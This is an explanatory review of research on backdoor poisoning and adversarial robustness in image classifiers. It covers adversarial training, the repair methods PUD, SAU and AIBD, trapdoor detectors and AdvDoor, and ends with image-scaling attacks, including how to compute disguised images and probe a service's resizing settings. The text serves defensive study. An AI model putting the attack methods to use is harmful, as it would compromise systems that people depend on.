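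A defender who checks only the class the attacker targeted can miss the largest loss. That class accounted for ANP's 52-point loss, but in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, it was never the one that lost most. Different repair methods also tended to damage different classes, even in the same backdoored network. A defender can measure these losses using only clean labelled images, without knowing the trigger.

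## Does adversarial training protect a model against backdoors?

Most backdoor defences rely on assumptions about what triggers look like. Adversarial training appears not to, but the first careful tests of whether it stops backdoors gave sharply conflicting results.

### When training made the backdoor stronger

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned data. One network in each pair had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training with L∞ perturbations found by PGD, of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attack added a small patch to the bottom-right corner of half the target class's images and left their correct labels unchanged.

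| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

One of the paper's NeurIPS 2020 reviewers pointed out that poisoning half a class is not very realistic. But the gap on CIFAR-10 was even wider when only a tenth of the class carried the patch, with an ASR of 15.2% after ordinary training and 88.9% after adversarial training. When half the class was poisoned again but the patch was a single pixel, the ASRs were 31.1% after ordinary training and 69.8% after adversarial training. Training with provable guarantees against small perturbations also made the backdoor stronger.

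Patches on correctly labelled images usually fail as backdoors because a network can recognise a bird without the patch. Adversarial training makes many of the bird's features unreliable, because PGD can erase faint textures that help identify it. PGD can't erase a black-and-white patch, since a budget of 8/255 lets a black pixel rise only from 0 to 8 and a white one fall only from 255 to 247. The patch therefore remains a reliable clue to the class while other clues disappear.

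As evidence, Weng and colleagues showed maps of the pixels that most affected each network's output. The adversarially trained network relied more on features that people would recognise. A NeurIPS reviewer found this evidence too weak because it came from one example image. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) accepted the effect but questioned calling it a general trade-off. It suggested the narrower claim that robust networks use different features and so learn triggers more readily when the triggers are consistent with the class.

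The evidence suggests that adversarial training makes networks more vulnerable to some backdoor attacks, but not all. Weng and colleagues found that it increased vulnerability to correctly labelled poison, while mislabelled poison worked about equally well under adversarial and ordinary training. On MNIST, they combined adversarial training with layers that filter noise from the network's internal features. The resulting network was robust, with 90.6% accuracy under PGD, and its backdoor attack success rate (ASR) of 20.8% was close to the ordinary network's 17.2%. On CIFAR-10, the same layers without adversarial training made the network more vulnerable to backdoors without making it more robust, raising the ASR to 99.6% while accuracy under PGD stayed at zero.

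### Changing the kind of perturbation

Gao and colleagues suspected that the earlier result depended on the choice of perturbation. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several perturbation budgets and types, including spatial perturbations, which move pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness.

When 0.5% of the training images carried a 3 by 3 patch but kept their correct labels, the ASR at first rose with the L∞ training budget, as Weng and colleagues had described. It was 100% at 12/255, where clean accuracy had dropped to about 80%. At 16/255 the ASR fell to nearly zero and clean accuracy was about 70%. Weng and colleagues had measured an ASR of 100% at 16/255, with 62.8% clean accuracy. They used a different network and poisoned ten times as many images, which may explain the discrepancy, but neither group isolated the cause.

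Spatial training did much better against the patch, cutting the attack success rate from 100% to 3.03% and leaving clean accuracy at 84.21%. A network trained on random warps instead had about the same clean accuracy, but its attack success rate was still 44.98%.

The results were reversed for a faint Hello Kitty image blended into the whole picture. L∞ training at only 4/255 reduced the attack success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%, with 87.17% clean accuracy, whereas spatial training left the attack success rate at about 80%. Every kind of adversarial training tested easily removed WaNet's warping backdoor.

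In a longer 2023 version of the paper, Gao and colleagues found the same division between patches and whole-image triggers on CIFAR-100 and on ten classes from ImageNet. Spatial training also worked against larger patches and most amounts of mislabelled poisoned data, but did poorly when the attacker poisoned 10% of the data. Against stronger blended triggers, L∞ training at 8/255 almost removed the backdoor when the trigger made up 15% of the image, and considerably weakened it at 20%.

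*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) still summarises the research as a trade-off between adversarial and backdoor robustness, but only for "certain types of adversarial attacks". Gao and colleagues' results support that limit, because they show that a network trained on one kind of change may resist a given trigger while one trained on another does not. Protection carries over between norms in a similarly uneven way.

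### Does the trigger have to fit inside the budget?

A simple explanation would be that adversarial training stops a trigger if the budget allows the change it makes to the image. The sizes of the two triggers provide a test of this explanation.

A 3 by 3 patch covers nine pixels, or 27 colour values. If the image underneath is mid-grey and the patch is black and white, each of these values changes by about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The L2 length of the change is:

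0.5 × √27 ≈ 2.6

Blending in a trigger t with a weight of 0.1 changes the image x by 0.1(t − x). No value can move by more than 25.5/255. If the trigger and the image differ by 100 brightness levels everywhere, each of the 3,072 values moves by 10/255, and the L2 length is:

(10/255) × √3072 ≈ 2.2

| Trigger | Change to each affected value | L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 patch on mid-grey | about 128/255 | 2.6 |
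| 10% blend, 100 levels apart | 10/255 | 2.2 |

Trigger size does not fully explain these results. The blend is far smaller than the patch in L∞ terms, which agrees with the finding that L∞ training stops blends more easily. But L∞ training with a budget of 4/255 stopped the blend, which is two and a half times that size, and a budget of 16/255 stopped the patch, which is about eight times that size. In L2 terms the two triggers are nearly the same size, yet Gao and colleagues almost eliminated the blend by training with an L2 budget of 128/255 (about 0.5), while L2 training did not reliably stop the patch.

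The results for spatial training fit the simple explanation even less well. Slightly bending a photograph can't produce a checkerboard in its corner, so the patch isn't an allowed change at any small spatial budget, yet spatial training gave the best protection against it.

Adversarial training also perturbs the poisoned images, searching for changes that make the attacker's label harder to predict. Once the network starts to associate the trigger with that label, damaging the trigger is an effective way to do this. The network then has to learn from damaged triggers, so the association may never become strong.

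Gao and colleagues conjecture that this is why warping works on patches. A shift of half a pixel can blur a fine checkerboard into grey but hardly changes a large cartoon. The same reasoning would explain the effect of L∞ noise. A change of 4/255 can cancel a good part of a pattern that moves pixel values by 10/255, but barely affects one that moves them by 128/255.

Some trigger patterns may also be easier to learn. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified classifier that a trigger works best in the direction in which ordinary data vary least, and reports the same tendency in a ResNet-18. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so a fine checkerboard is probably close to such a direction. The experiments used ordinary training, so they don't show whether adversarial training changes this.

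### When the trigger does fit

Adversarial training can stop a trigger that falls outside its perturbation budget, but there is a good theoretical reason to expect protection when the trigger falls inside it. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) considers a defender who knows the set of changes that the trigger must come from and can minimise the worst-case loss over that set.

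Suppose an attacker adds a faint X to pictures of the digit 7 and labels them 0. To fit these poisoned pictures, the network has to classify a 7 with an X as a 0. But adversarial training also requires it to classify every clean 7 as a 7 after any allowed change, including the addition of the X, and it can't do both. With enough data, the defender will therefore either get a network that ignores the trigger or see an unusually high training loss, a sign that someone may have tampered with the data.

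Manoj and Blum tested adversarial training against a backdoor on MNIST. Their trigger was an X that changed no pixel by more than 0.3, the same limit they used for perturbations in adversarial training. They poisoned between 5% and 30% of the training data. With ordinary training, the attack success rate was 100% at every level of poisoning. With adversarial training, it was between 0% and 5% for nearly all target digits and reached 6% for one.

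The adversarially trained network also showed the warning sign, a high error rate on its own training images. With 0 as the target digit, it misclassified 7% of them when 5% were poisoned and 33% when 30% were poisoned, which suggests that it had not learned the false labels. The ordinary network fitted the false labels and misclassified about 1% in both cases. At the highest level of poisoning, the adversarially trained network also became somewhat worse on clean test images, with an error rate of 6% instead of 2%.

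Weng and colleagues had found the opposite with the same dataset and the same budget of 0.3. Their poisoned images had correct labels, so the training data contained no such contradiction. Their patch was also not restricted to the budget. A trigger in correctly labelled images should still fail if it fits within the budget, because adding it to a picture of another digit would be an allowed change, and adversarial training would require the network to keep its prediction.

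This protection depends on how well the training succeeds. Adversarially trained networks typically misclassify about half of CIFAR-10 images under attack at 8/255. The network has not learned to ignore every allowed change to those images, so a small trigger might still work on some of them.

In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is what the picture shows, such as a type of object outside the network's normal classes, rather than a small change to the image. The usual kinds of perturbation budget don't cover the difference between two entirely different pictures. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) includes poisoned networks that had undergone adversarial training with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. These networks put backdoor images in the attacker's class about as often as they classified ordinary images correctly.

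### Combining warps and noise

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose between spatial and L∞ training. Gao and colleagues therefore combined them in a method called composite adversarial training. For every training image, it first searches for a small warp that raises the loss, then for L∞ noise that raises the loss of the warped image further. The network trains on the result:

x″ = warp(x) + δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 2/255

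They compared it with other defences on seven attacks: three patch attacks with false labels, the Label-Consistent attack, two blend attacks and WaNet. The table shows the average clean accuracy and the average and highest ASR across the seven.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: accuracy / average ASR / highest ASR | CIFAR-100: accuracy / average ASR / highest ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.41% / 97.24% / 100% | 75.89% / 97.85% / 99.91% |
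| NAD | 88.20% / 7.77% / 18.62% | 61.80% / 20.80% / 66.89% |
| ABL | 80.48% / 61.16% / 98.83% | 64.32% / 45.09% / 85.95% |
| Composite adversarial training | 81.60% / 2.44% / 5.48% | 56.18% / 5.46% / 22.88% |

Composite training was the most consistent of these defences and, unlike NAD, needs no trusted clean images. But on CIFAR-10 it lowered clean accuracy by about 13 points, twice as much as NAD did. A defender with a few hundred or thousand trusted images might reasonably accept NAD's higher ASR in exchange for its smaller loss of accuracy. The figures for ABL may understate its performance, because Gao and colleagues changed the loss threshold its designers had used.

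The defence needed both L∞ and spatial training, because L∞ training alone didn't stop patch triggers and spatial training alone didn't stop blended triggers. Replacing the L∞ noise with L2 or perceptual changes made little difference as long as training still included spatial warps. Combining L∞ noise with perceptual changes, without the warps, failed against patch triggers.

The defence did worst on CIFAR-100, where an attack that blends random noise into images kept an ASR of 22.88%. NAD reduced the ASR of the same attack to 12.39%, and ABL reduced it to 0.08%. The 2023 version of the method uses larger perturbation budgets and mixes some random perturbations with the adversarial ones to recover a little clean accuracy. Gao and colleagues report that it still did not fully stop a trigger made of faint waves, or a patch trigger when the attacker poisoned 5% or 10% of the data.

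There is little evidence on how well adversarial training works against attackers who adapt to it. Gao and colleagues designed an attack that makes small changes to correctly labelled training images, so that a network adversarially trained on them should learn to respond to the trigger. Because finding the best changes directly would mean retraining the network at every step, the attack instead looks for changes that push the network's parameters in the same direction as the attacker's goal would, and retrains only occasionally.

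The backdoor attack was tested against L∞ adversarial training at 8/255, but not against the composite method. With this adversarial training, the attack success rate never exceeded 2.79%. With ordinary training, it was 1.66%, 25.10% and 48.68% when the poisoned images could be changed by at most 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, respectively.

These figures are probably low because the attack was weak. With the same 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and the same training budget, Weng and colleagues achieved 88.9% with a plain patch, although on a different network. An attack designed for a particular defence should do at least as well as one that ignores it. Gao and colleagues suspected that their optimisation problem was too hard to solve well. A large block of solid colour might work better against the composite method, because a small warp would hardly alter it and noise of 2/255 couldn't hide it.

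### Effects on other backdoor defences

Adversarial training may also change how well other defences work. Weng and colleagues tested Spectral Signatures, which removes training images with unusual internal representations. On CIFAR-10, 81.6% of the images it removed were poisoned when the network was trained normally and the poisoned images had false labels. With adversarial training and correct labels, only 50.1% were poisoned, which is about what random removal would achieve, since half the class was poisoned. After the clean-up, the attack still succeeded 97.1% of the time.

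Neural Cleanse, by contrast, benefited from adversarial training. After it repaired CIFAR-10 networks with a complex watermark as the trigger, the attack success rate was 39.3% for an ordinary network and 1.2% for an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, the rates were 39.8% and 4.0%. Weng and colleagues suggest combining Neural Cleanse with adversarial training as a quick way to get robustness to both backdoor and adversarial attacks.

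In both comparisons, the ordinary network was trained on mislabelled poisoned images and the adversarially trained one on correctly labelled ones, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the adversarial training. Tests of hidden triggers on ordinary networks showed that correct labels alone can make poisoned images harder to separate from clean ones.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

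Some networks trained on clean data still respond to a fixed trigger, a weakness that Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) call a natural backdoor in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. In one ordinary ImageNet network, they found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels that made it assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. An attacker needs only the trained network and a few images to search for such a patch.

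Poisoned data can't be the cause here, so these cases directly test whether adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to triggers. Tao and colleagues examined ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different L2 perturbation budgets. At small budgets, they consistently found patches with an attack success rate above 70%. At a budget of 5, a successful patch had to exceed their size limit, which they based on triggers in planted backdoors. That network's clean accuracy was 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for the ordinarily trained network.

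In another search, for triggers that alter an image's overall style, the attack success rate fell to 20% at a budget of 1, but a trigger found at a budget of 3 worked 60% of the time. More adversarial training did not steadily reduce the model's vulnerability to these triggers.

Training on the triggers themselves worked better. Tao and colleagues repeatedly generated new patches that fooled a CIFAR-10 network, then trained it to classify the patched images correctly. The success rate of newly generated patches fell from 94.99% to 26.93%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.07% to 91.04%. But a trigger that made images look like a sunrise still worked 73.28% of the time, down from 89.87%. When they trained on style changes instead, the sunrise trigger's success rate dropped to 35.83%, but patches still succeeded 82.12% of the time. Triggers that mix in half of another picture still worked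 every time after either kind of training.

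## Can one method remove backdoors and resist adversarial examples?

Adversarial training from scratch on poisoned data stops some backdoors and strengthens others. Other methods start with a backdoored network and train it on its own adversarial examples to remove the backdoor. If this works, the training might also make the network robust to adversarial examples.

### Where a backdoored network's adversarial examples end up

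An untargeted adversarial attack alters an image to make a network assign it to any wrong class. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran such attacks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. A clean network classified the altered images almost evenly across the ten classes. A backdoored network whose target was class 0 classified more than 40% of them as class 0, even though the attack used no information about the trigger or the target.

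The pattern held for every target class and for several triggers, including blended images, faint waves (SIG) and warps (WaNet). It also held on traffic signs and on ten ImageNet classes, with both L2 and L∞ perturbations.

Niu and colleagues then compared the features that the last convolutional layer computes. For the WaNet backdoor on CIFAR-10, the features of adversarial examples made for the backdoored network were on average 0.90 from those of triggered images, but 2.64 from those of adversarial examples made for a clean network. The gap was smaller for BadNets patches on traffic signs, where the distances were 0.87 and 1.18. They suggest that some neurons learn to respond to the trigger, and that these neurons are then the easiest for an adversarial attack to activate.

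The feature distances are fairly weak evidence for this explanation. A network's last features determine its answer, so two images it assigns to the same class will usually have similar features anyway. A better test would also have measured the distance to ordinary images of the target class.

There is also a proof for linear classifiers. It assumes that clean images vary in only some of the possible directions in pixel space, and that the attacker adds a fixed pattern P to ℓ training images. If P points in a direction that clean images don't use, only the poisoned images determine how the classifier responds to that direction. An adversarial perturbation r will then tend to use it too. With r_P as the part of r that lies along the trigger, the result is:

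|r_P| / |r| ≥ 0.414a / √( (0.414a)² + (a + c)² )

Here a = ℓ|P|², so it grows with the number of poisoned images and the size of the trigger. The term c = √2·K / (e^τ + K), where K is the number of classes, shrinks as the classifier gets clean images right by a larger margin τ.

This lower bound never exceeds about 0.38, however large a becomes. That is far more than chance, since a random direction among CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values would typically have only 1% or 2% of its length along the trigger. But a perturbation at the bound would be about 67 degrees from the trigger, so the theorem doesn't justify Niu and colleagues' conclusion that the two are very similar.

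### Progressive Unified Defence

Niu and colleagues built a repair method on this link, called Progressive Unified Defence (PUD). The defender has a backdoored network and a small set of labelled images, some of which may be poisoned. An outlier filter called SPECTRE first removes the most suspicious images. The method then repeats five steps:

1. Compute an untargeted adversarial example from each remaining image and train the network to give it the image's original label.
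2. Train on the unaltered images to recover the clean accuracy lost in step 1.
3. Update a "teacher" network, whose parameters are a running average of the successive repaired versions. In step 1, the network being repaired also learns to match the teacher's outputs.
4. Compare the teacher's class scores with those of the original backdoored network on every image. Flag the images on which they disagree most, then run SPECTRE again.
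5. Train on the flagged images in reverse, raising the loss on their labels, with a penalty that limits how far the parameters move.

Step 1 should weaken the backdoor because many of the adversarial examples resemble triggered images but have labels from every class. The network therefore learns that trigger-like features don't indicate the target class. Step 4 uses the progress made so far. If a poisoned picture of a frog is labelled "bird", the original network will classify it as a bird, while a partly repaired teacher may classify it as a frog. As the backdoor fades, step 1 gradually becomes ordinary adversarial training.

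An earlier version of PUD by Mu, Niu and colleagues, in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via Connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, lacked SPECTRE, the teacher and the unlearning step. The table compares PUD with three specialised repair methods on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR), in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | NAD | Neural Cleanse | ANP | PUD |
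|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.67 / 100 | 88.09 / 2.17 | 93.73 / 0.83 | 93.39 / 1.66 | 93.34 / 1.44 |
| Blended | 94.63 / 100 | 90.13 / 1.60 | 93.28 / 0.63 | 92.03 / 1.81 | 92.01 / 0.55 |
| SIG | 94.81 / 98.96 | 90.26 / 4.59 | 92.23 / 1.79 | 92.48 / 1.27 | 92.48 / 0.31 |
| Input-Aware | 94.65 / 99.24 | 94.23 / 4.59 | Failed | 93.42 / 1.36 | 92.32 / 0.53 |
| WaNet | 94.15 / 99.50 | 94.02 / 8.37 | Failed | 93.36 / 0.62 | 94.07 / 0.76 |

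PUD did about as well as ANP, the best of the three across all five attacks. PUD's main advantage is that it doesn't need clean data. The other methods had clean samples amounting to 5% of the training set, while PUD had a random 10% of the poisoned training set. The differences were larger on the ten ImageNet classes, where PUD reduced the ASR of a BadNets patch to 1.52%, compared with 2.96% for ANP and 51.04% for NAD.

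The next table compares PUD with two forms of adversarial training, giving clean accuracy and then accuracy under PGD attack, in per cent.

| Dataset | Adversarial training | TRADES | PUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.46 / 77.49 | 84.81 / 71.07 | 92.32 / 76.13 |
| GTSRB | 92.16 / 70.77 | 94.30 / 74.01 | 98.45 / 68.46 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 94.31 / 79.18 | 91.26 / 77.75 | 94.54 / 79.89 |

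PUD seems almost as robust as adversarial training, with higher clean accuracy, but the attack was probably mild. Niu and colleagues give no perturbation budget for it, but ordinary adversarial training scored 77.49% against it on CIFAR-10, compared with the usual score of around 50% at the common L∞ budget of 8/255. In a separate experiment with a Blended backdoor, PUD's robust accuracy was 59.35%, compared with 76.13% in the first experiment. Niu and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack, so it's unclear how PUD would rank in a standard test.

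That separate experiment also tested the added components one at a time. The earlier version had 50.64% robust accuracy and an ASR of 1.15%. Adding the teacher raised robust accuracy to 56.74%, and adding SPECTRE raised it to 61.13%, but neither changed the ASR much. Adding the unlearning step cut the ASR to 0.48% but barely changed robust accuracy, which was 50.67%. PUD's protection against backdoors and its resistance to adversarial examples therefore come partly from different components.

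The repair experiments included only one attack that keeps the correct labels, SIG. They did not include Narcissus, the Label-Consistent attack or Qi and colleagues' attack, which hides poisoned images among clean ones in feature space. None of the attacks tested was designed to defeat PUD.

A backdoor that survives adversarial training, such as Weng and colleagues' patch on CIFAR-10, would be a useful test. Small perturbations can't imitate such a patch, so a network with this backdoor may have few adversarial examples that resemble triggered images for step 1 to use.

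### Unlearning only the relevant adversarial examples

Many adversarial examples are unrelated to the backdoor, and training on all of them lowers clean accuracy. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, therefore look for the ones related to it. Their method, SAU, keeps one copy of the backdoored network unchanged and repairs another. If the trigger still works after the repair, both networks will label a triggered frog "bird". Images with a working trigger are therefore always shared adversarial examples, meaning altered images that both networks put in the same wrong class.

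This leads to a chain of inequalities:

R_bd ≤ R_sub ≤ R_adv

R_bd is the share of images on which the trigger still works, and R_adv is the share for which some allowed change causes an error. R_sub lies between them because, for images on which the trigger worked before the repair, it counts only shared errors. Lowering R_sub therefore limits the backdoor without requiring the network to resist every adversarial example. The proof assumes that the trigger's change is within the perturbation budget.

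For each clean image, SAU takes five PGD steps to find a change that makes the backdoored network and the repaired network give the same wrong answer. It then trains the repaired network on the clean image and adds a penalty of −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the repaired network assigns to the backdoored network's wrong answer on the changed image. The penalty is about 2.3 when p is 0.9 and about 0.1 when p is 0.1.

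On Tiny ImageNet, SAU reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of a Blended backdoor to 0.02% and left clean accuracy at 51.47%. Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning left the ASR at 38.03% and clean accuracy at 46.39%. SAU also worked when the attacker had poisoned half of CIFAR-10, leaving an ASR of 4.63% for Blended and 2.31% for BadNets.

SAU stopped WaNet on CIFAR-10 but not on Tiny ImageNet. Wei and colleagues attribute this to how much the warp changes the image. The largest change to any colour value averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10 and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet, while SAU searched only for changes up to 0.2. These figures fit the explanation, but it can't be complete, because a white BadNets patch changes most of the pixels it covers by more than 0.2, yet SAU reduced its ASR to 1.53% on CIFAR-10.

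SAU uses adversarial examples only to remove backdoors. The repaired network can avoid the penalty by putting an adversarial example in a different wrong class from the one the backdoored network chose, which doesn't make it robust to adversarial examples. The "robust accuracy" that Wei and colleagues report is the share of triggered images that receive their true label. For the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, it was only 64.89%, although the attack success rate had fallen to 6.14%.

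### Attacking the poisoned images themselves

The methods described so far perturb images without a trigger. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, instead applied PGD to triggered images. A backdoored network classifies a triggered frog as a "bird" with very high confidence, so PGD needs more steps to change the prediction. The new prediction is often the true class, "frog". In each of six backdoor attacks, at least 40% of the altered triggered images received their true label.

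*How to Train a Backdoor-Robust Model on a Poisoned Dataset* (2024) also reports that poisoned images withstand perturbations better than clean ones. In *ABDP*, Yuan, Zhu and colleagues use untargeted attacks to detect whether a network has a backdoor and identify the target class.

Yin and colleagues' method, AIBD, trains a network on the poisoned data and runs PGD on every training image. It records how many steps PGD needs to change the network's prediction for each image, and which class the prediction changes to. AIBD treats the images that need the most steps as poisoned and replaces their labels with the classes PGD found. It then trains a new network on the corrected data.

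The defender doesn't know how many images are poisoned, so AIBD starts by relabelling 20% of the images and lowers this share by two percentage points at a time. If the share is too high, many clean images get wrong labels and accuracy drops. AIBD stops lowering the share when accuracy has recovered.

Across six attacks on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, Yin and colleagues measured an average ASR of 0.33% and clean accuracy of about 85%, compared with about 87% without a defence. On traffic signs, the ASR was 0.08% and clean accuracy was almost unchanged. Averaged over five attacks, AIBD found 98.35% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged 1.35% of the clean ones. It was less successful when only 1% of the data was poisoned, because the weaker backdoor made poisoned images harder to distinguish.

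Abad and colleagues later got very different results when they included AIBD in their comparison of defences. On CIFAR-100, its average clean accuracy was between 2.8% and 3.6% at every level of poisoning. Random guessing would score 1%, and the same types of network scored between 72% and 91% without poisoning or a defence. On ImageNet-1K, AIBD did not finish within ten hours.

The attacks can't explain the low accuracy, because it was 3.6% even when no images were poisoned. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues had measured 87.26% accuracy with AIBD and 88.28% without it. Wrongly relabelling a fifth of the training images wouldn't normally reduce a network's accuracy to 3% either.

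Abad and colleagues used AIBD's default settings, which were chosen for ten classes and may not suit a hundred. The re-test therefore shows that the published version can't be used on CIFAR-100 as it is, but not that the idea behind AIBD fails there. Yin and colleagues didn't measure robust accuracy, so AIBD is no evidence for a combined defence.

### Planting a backdoor to catch adversarial examples

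Defenders can also use backdoors against adversarial attacks. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) plants backdoors, called trapdoors, in the defender's own network. An attacker searching for an adversarial example should be drawn to a trapdoor because it offers an easier route to the target class than any natural weakness.

For each class they want to protect, the defenders train a separate trapdoor into the network and record its signature, the pattern of neuron activity it produces in an intermediate layer. A detector then compares the activity produced by each incoming image with these signatures and flags the image if the match is too close. Shan and colleagues proved that adversarial examples for such a network should have features close to those of the trapdoor. Their detector detected attacks including PGD and BPDA with high accuracy, and the trapdoors had little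 effect on ordinary classification.

The threat model assumes the attacker has the network and its parameters but not the detector or the training data. Such an attacker could copy the network, remove the trapdoors and compute adversarial examples on the cleaned copy. Shan and colleagues found that these examples didn't transfer to the protected network.

But shortly before publication, Shan and colleagues worked with an outside researcher on attacks aimed at weak points in the design. These "trapdoor-vaulting" attacks weakened the defence, and the team had only preliminary ideas for countering them. The adversarial examples that are easiest to find may use the trapdoor, but others still exist, and an attacker who knows about trapdoors can look for those.

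Trapdoors are also hard to combine with the repair methods above. PUD and SAU try to remove any shortcut that adversarial examples reveal, and a trapdoor is such a shortcut. A defender who downloaded a network would have to repair it before planting the trapdoors.

### How attackers use the link

An attacker can use an adversarial perturbation as a backdoor trigger. AdvDoor does this with a universal perturbation, a single pattern that pushes many different images towards one class. Unpoisoned networks already respond to such a pattern, so poisoning only has to strengthen that response. Triggered images should then have features closer to those of the target class, which makes them harder to detect as outliers.

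Niu and colleagues tested how well several methods filter out poisoned images, using 5,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. SPECTRE found 2,740 of the AdvDoor images, compared with 4,259 for BadNets and more than 4,800 for Blended. The older Spectral Signatures method found 3,437 AdvDoor images, about as many as for the other attacks, so AdvDoor doesn't evade every outlier detector equally well. PUD found 4,988 AdvDoor images. This result covers only filtering, because they didn't include AdvDoor when they tested PUD's repaired networks.

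AdvDoor's success varies greatly between datasets. In Abad and colleagues' experiments, it barely worked on ImageNet-1K, even without a defence. Its average ASR was below 6% on MNIST, but between 96% and 100% on CIFAR-100, depending on the network.

AdvDoor chooses its trigger and then poisons the network. In a 2020 paper on "evil twins", Pang and colleagues instead optimised the trigger and the backdoored network together, according to Niu and colleagues. An attacker who can adjust both has more freedom than one who can adjust only the image or only the network. For example, they could use a fainter trigger and make the network more sensitive to it. The joint attack requires control over training, so it threatens people who download finished networks more than those who train their own on collected data.

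### Is a trade-off unavoidable?

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* examines the relationship between backdoors and adversarial defences mathematically. Its backdoors are watermarks, which the owner of a network plants in order to recognise stolen copies. The main theorem is that every learning task allows at least one of three things:

- **A watermark.** The owner can train an accurate network and produce test images on which anyone who uses it will make unusually many errors. Users with limited computing power can't remove this behaviour or tell the test images from ordinary ones, but someone who trains their own network from scratch can answer them correctly.
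- **An adversarial defence.** The defender can train an accurate network that, for any set of images an attacker with limited computing power submits, either keeps the error rate low or detects the attack.
- **A transferable attack.** The attacker can produce images that look like ordinary data and fool every defender with comparable resources.

A task can allow both a watermark and an adversarial defence, so the theorem doesn't force a choice between backdoors and robustness. The paper constructs such tasks. They have bounded VC dimension, which means there is a limit to how many examples the possible classifiers can label in every possible way. All tasks with this property allow a defence, even against attackers with unlimited computing power, but the watermarks are secure only against fast attackers.

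Transferable attacks also exist, but the paper's example is for an artificial task built with fully homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data. The paper proves that any task with such an attack must be computationally complex. It doesn't establish whether such attacks exist for recognising photographs or traffic signs.

These definitions also differ from the attacks in the experiments. A BadNets patch can be plainly visible, but the definition of a watermark requires test images that look like ordinary data. PUD must label every image, while the adversarial defence may refuse to answer. The theorem therefore doesn't predict whether PUD will work. It does suggest how much computing power a defender might need, because about T² steps of computation are enough to build a defence against an attacker limited to T steps, whenever one exists under the paper's assumptions.

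The paper also describes work by Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that someone who trains a classifier can use cryptography to plant a backdoor that no observer with realistic computing power can detect. It might still be possible to remove such a backdoor without detecting it. The paper notes that randomised smoothing, a defence against adversarial examples, may do this as a side effect. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions.

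## How does rescaling turn one image into another, and how is this prevented?

Most of the defences described so far work on the network, its training data or the image it receives. An image-scaling attack, such as the one Xiao and colleagues used to turn a sheep into a wolf, happens earlier, when the image is resized. A resizing algorithm is a short, fixed calculation, so researchers could work out exactly what the attack exploits, which is much harder with a neural network.

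### Computing the attack image

The attacker starts with two pictures. The source S is full-size and shows what a person should see. The target T has the network's input size and shows what the network should receive. The attacker then looks for the smallest change Δ to the source that makes its shrunken version match the target:

minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ tolerance

Every colour value in S + Δ must also stay between 0 and 255. The tolerance limits the error in the shrunken image, not the change to the full-size one, so it is not a perturbation budget. Xiao and colleagues set it to 1% of the brightness range, so every value in the network's input had to be within about 2.5 levels of the target.

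This problem is easier to solve than the search for an adversarial example. Each output pixel is a weighted average of source pixels, and the weights don't depend on the picture. The common libraries shrink the width first and then the height, so two matrices describe the whole operation on an image A:

scale(A) = L · A · R

R shrinks the width and L shrinks the height. The attacker works backwards, first altering a reduced-width copy of the source so that shrinking its height produces the target. They then alter the full-size source so that shrinking its width produces this altered copy. Each stage splits into separate problems for single columns or rows, which an ordinary optimisation program can solve.

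An attacker who can run the resizing function but can't read its code can measure the weights by shrinking only the height of a black square image with a white diagonal. The brightness of each pixel in the result gives one entry of L, apart from small rounding errors.

The attack works poorly for some pairs of images, such as a black target hidden in a white source, which leaves visible dark dots. The source image must also be sufficiently larger than the network's input. Cropping, blurring or rotating the image before resizing can disrupt the attack, although an attacker who knows about the step can sometimes compensate for it.

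### Working out the resizing settings

To carry out a scaling attack, an attacker needs to know the resizing algorithm and the network's input size, which companies that offer image recognition over the internet don't publish. Xiao and colleagues tested whether an outsider could work out both.

They hid pictures of a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat in each probe image. Each picture would appear only if the service used one particular combination of algorithm and size, so the returned label revealed the combination. They considered 100 sizes, two libraries and three algorithms. With four combinations per probe, this took at most 150 queries and a few minutes.

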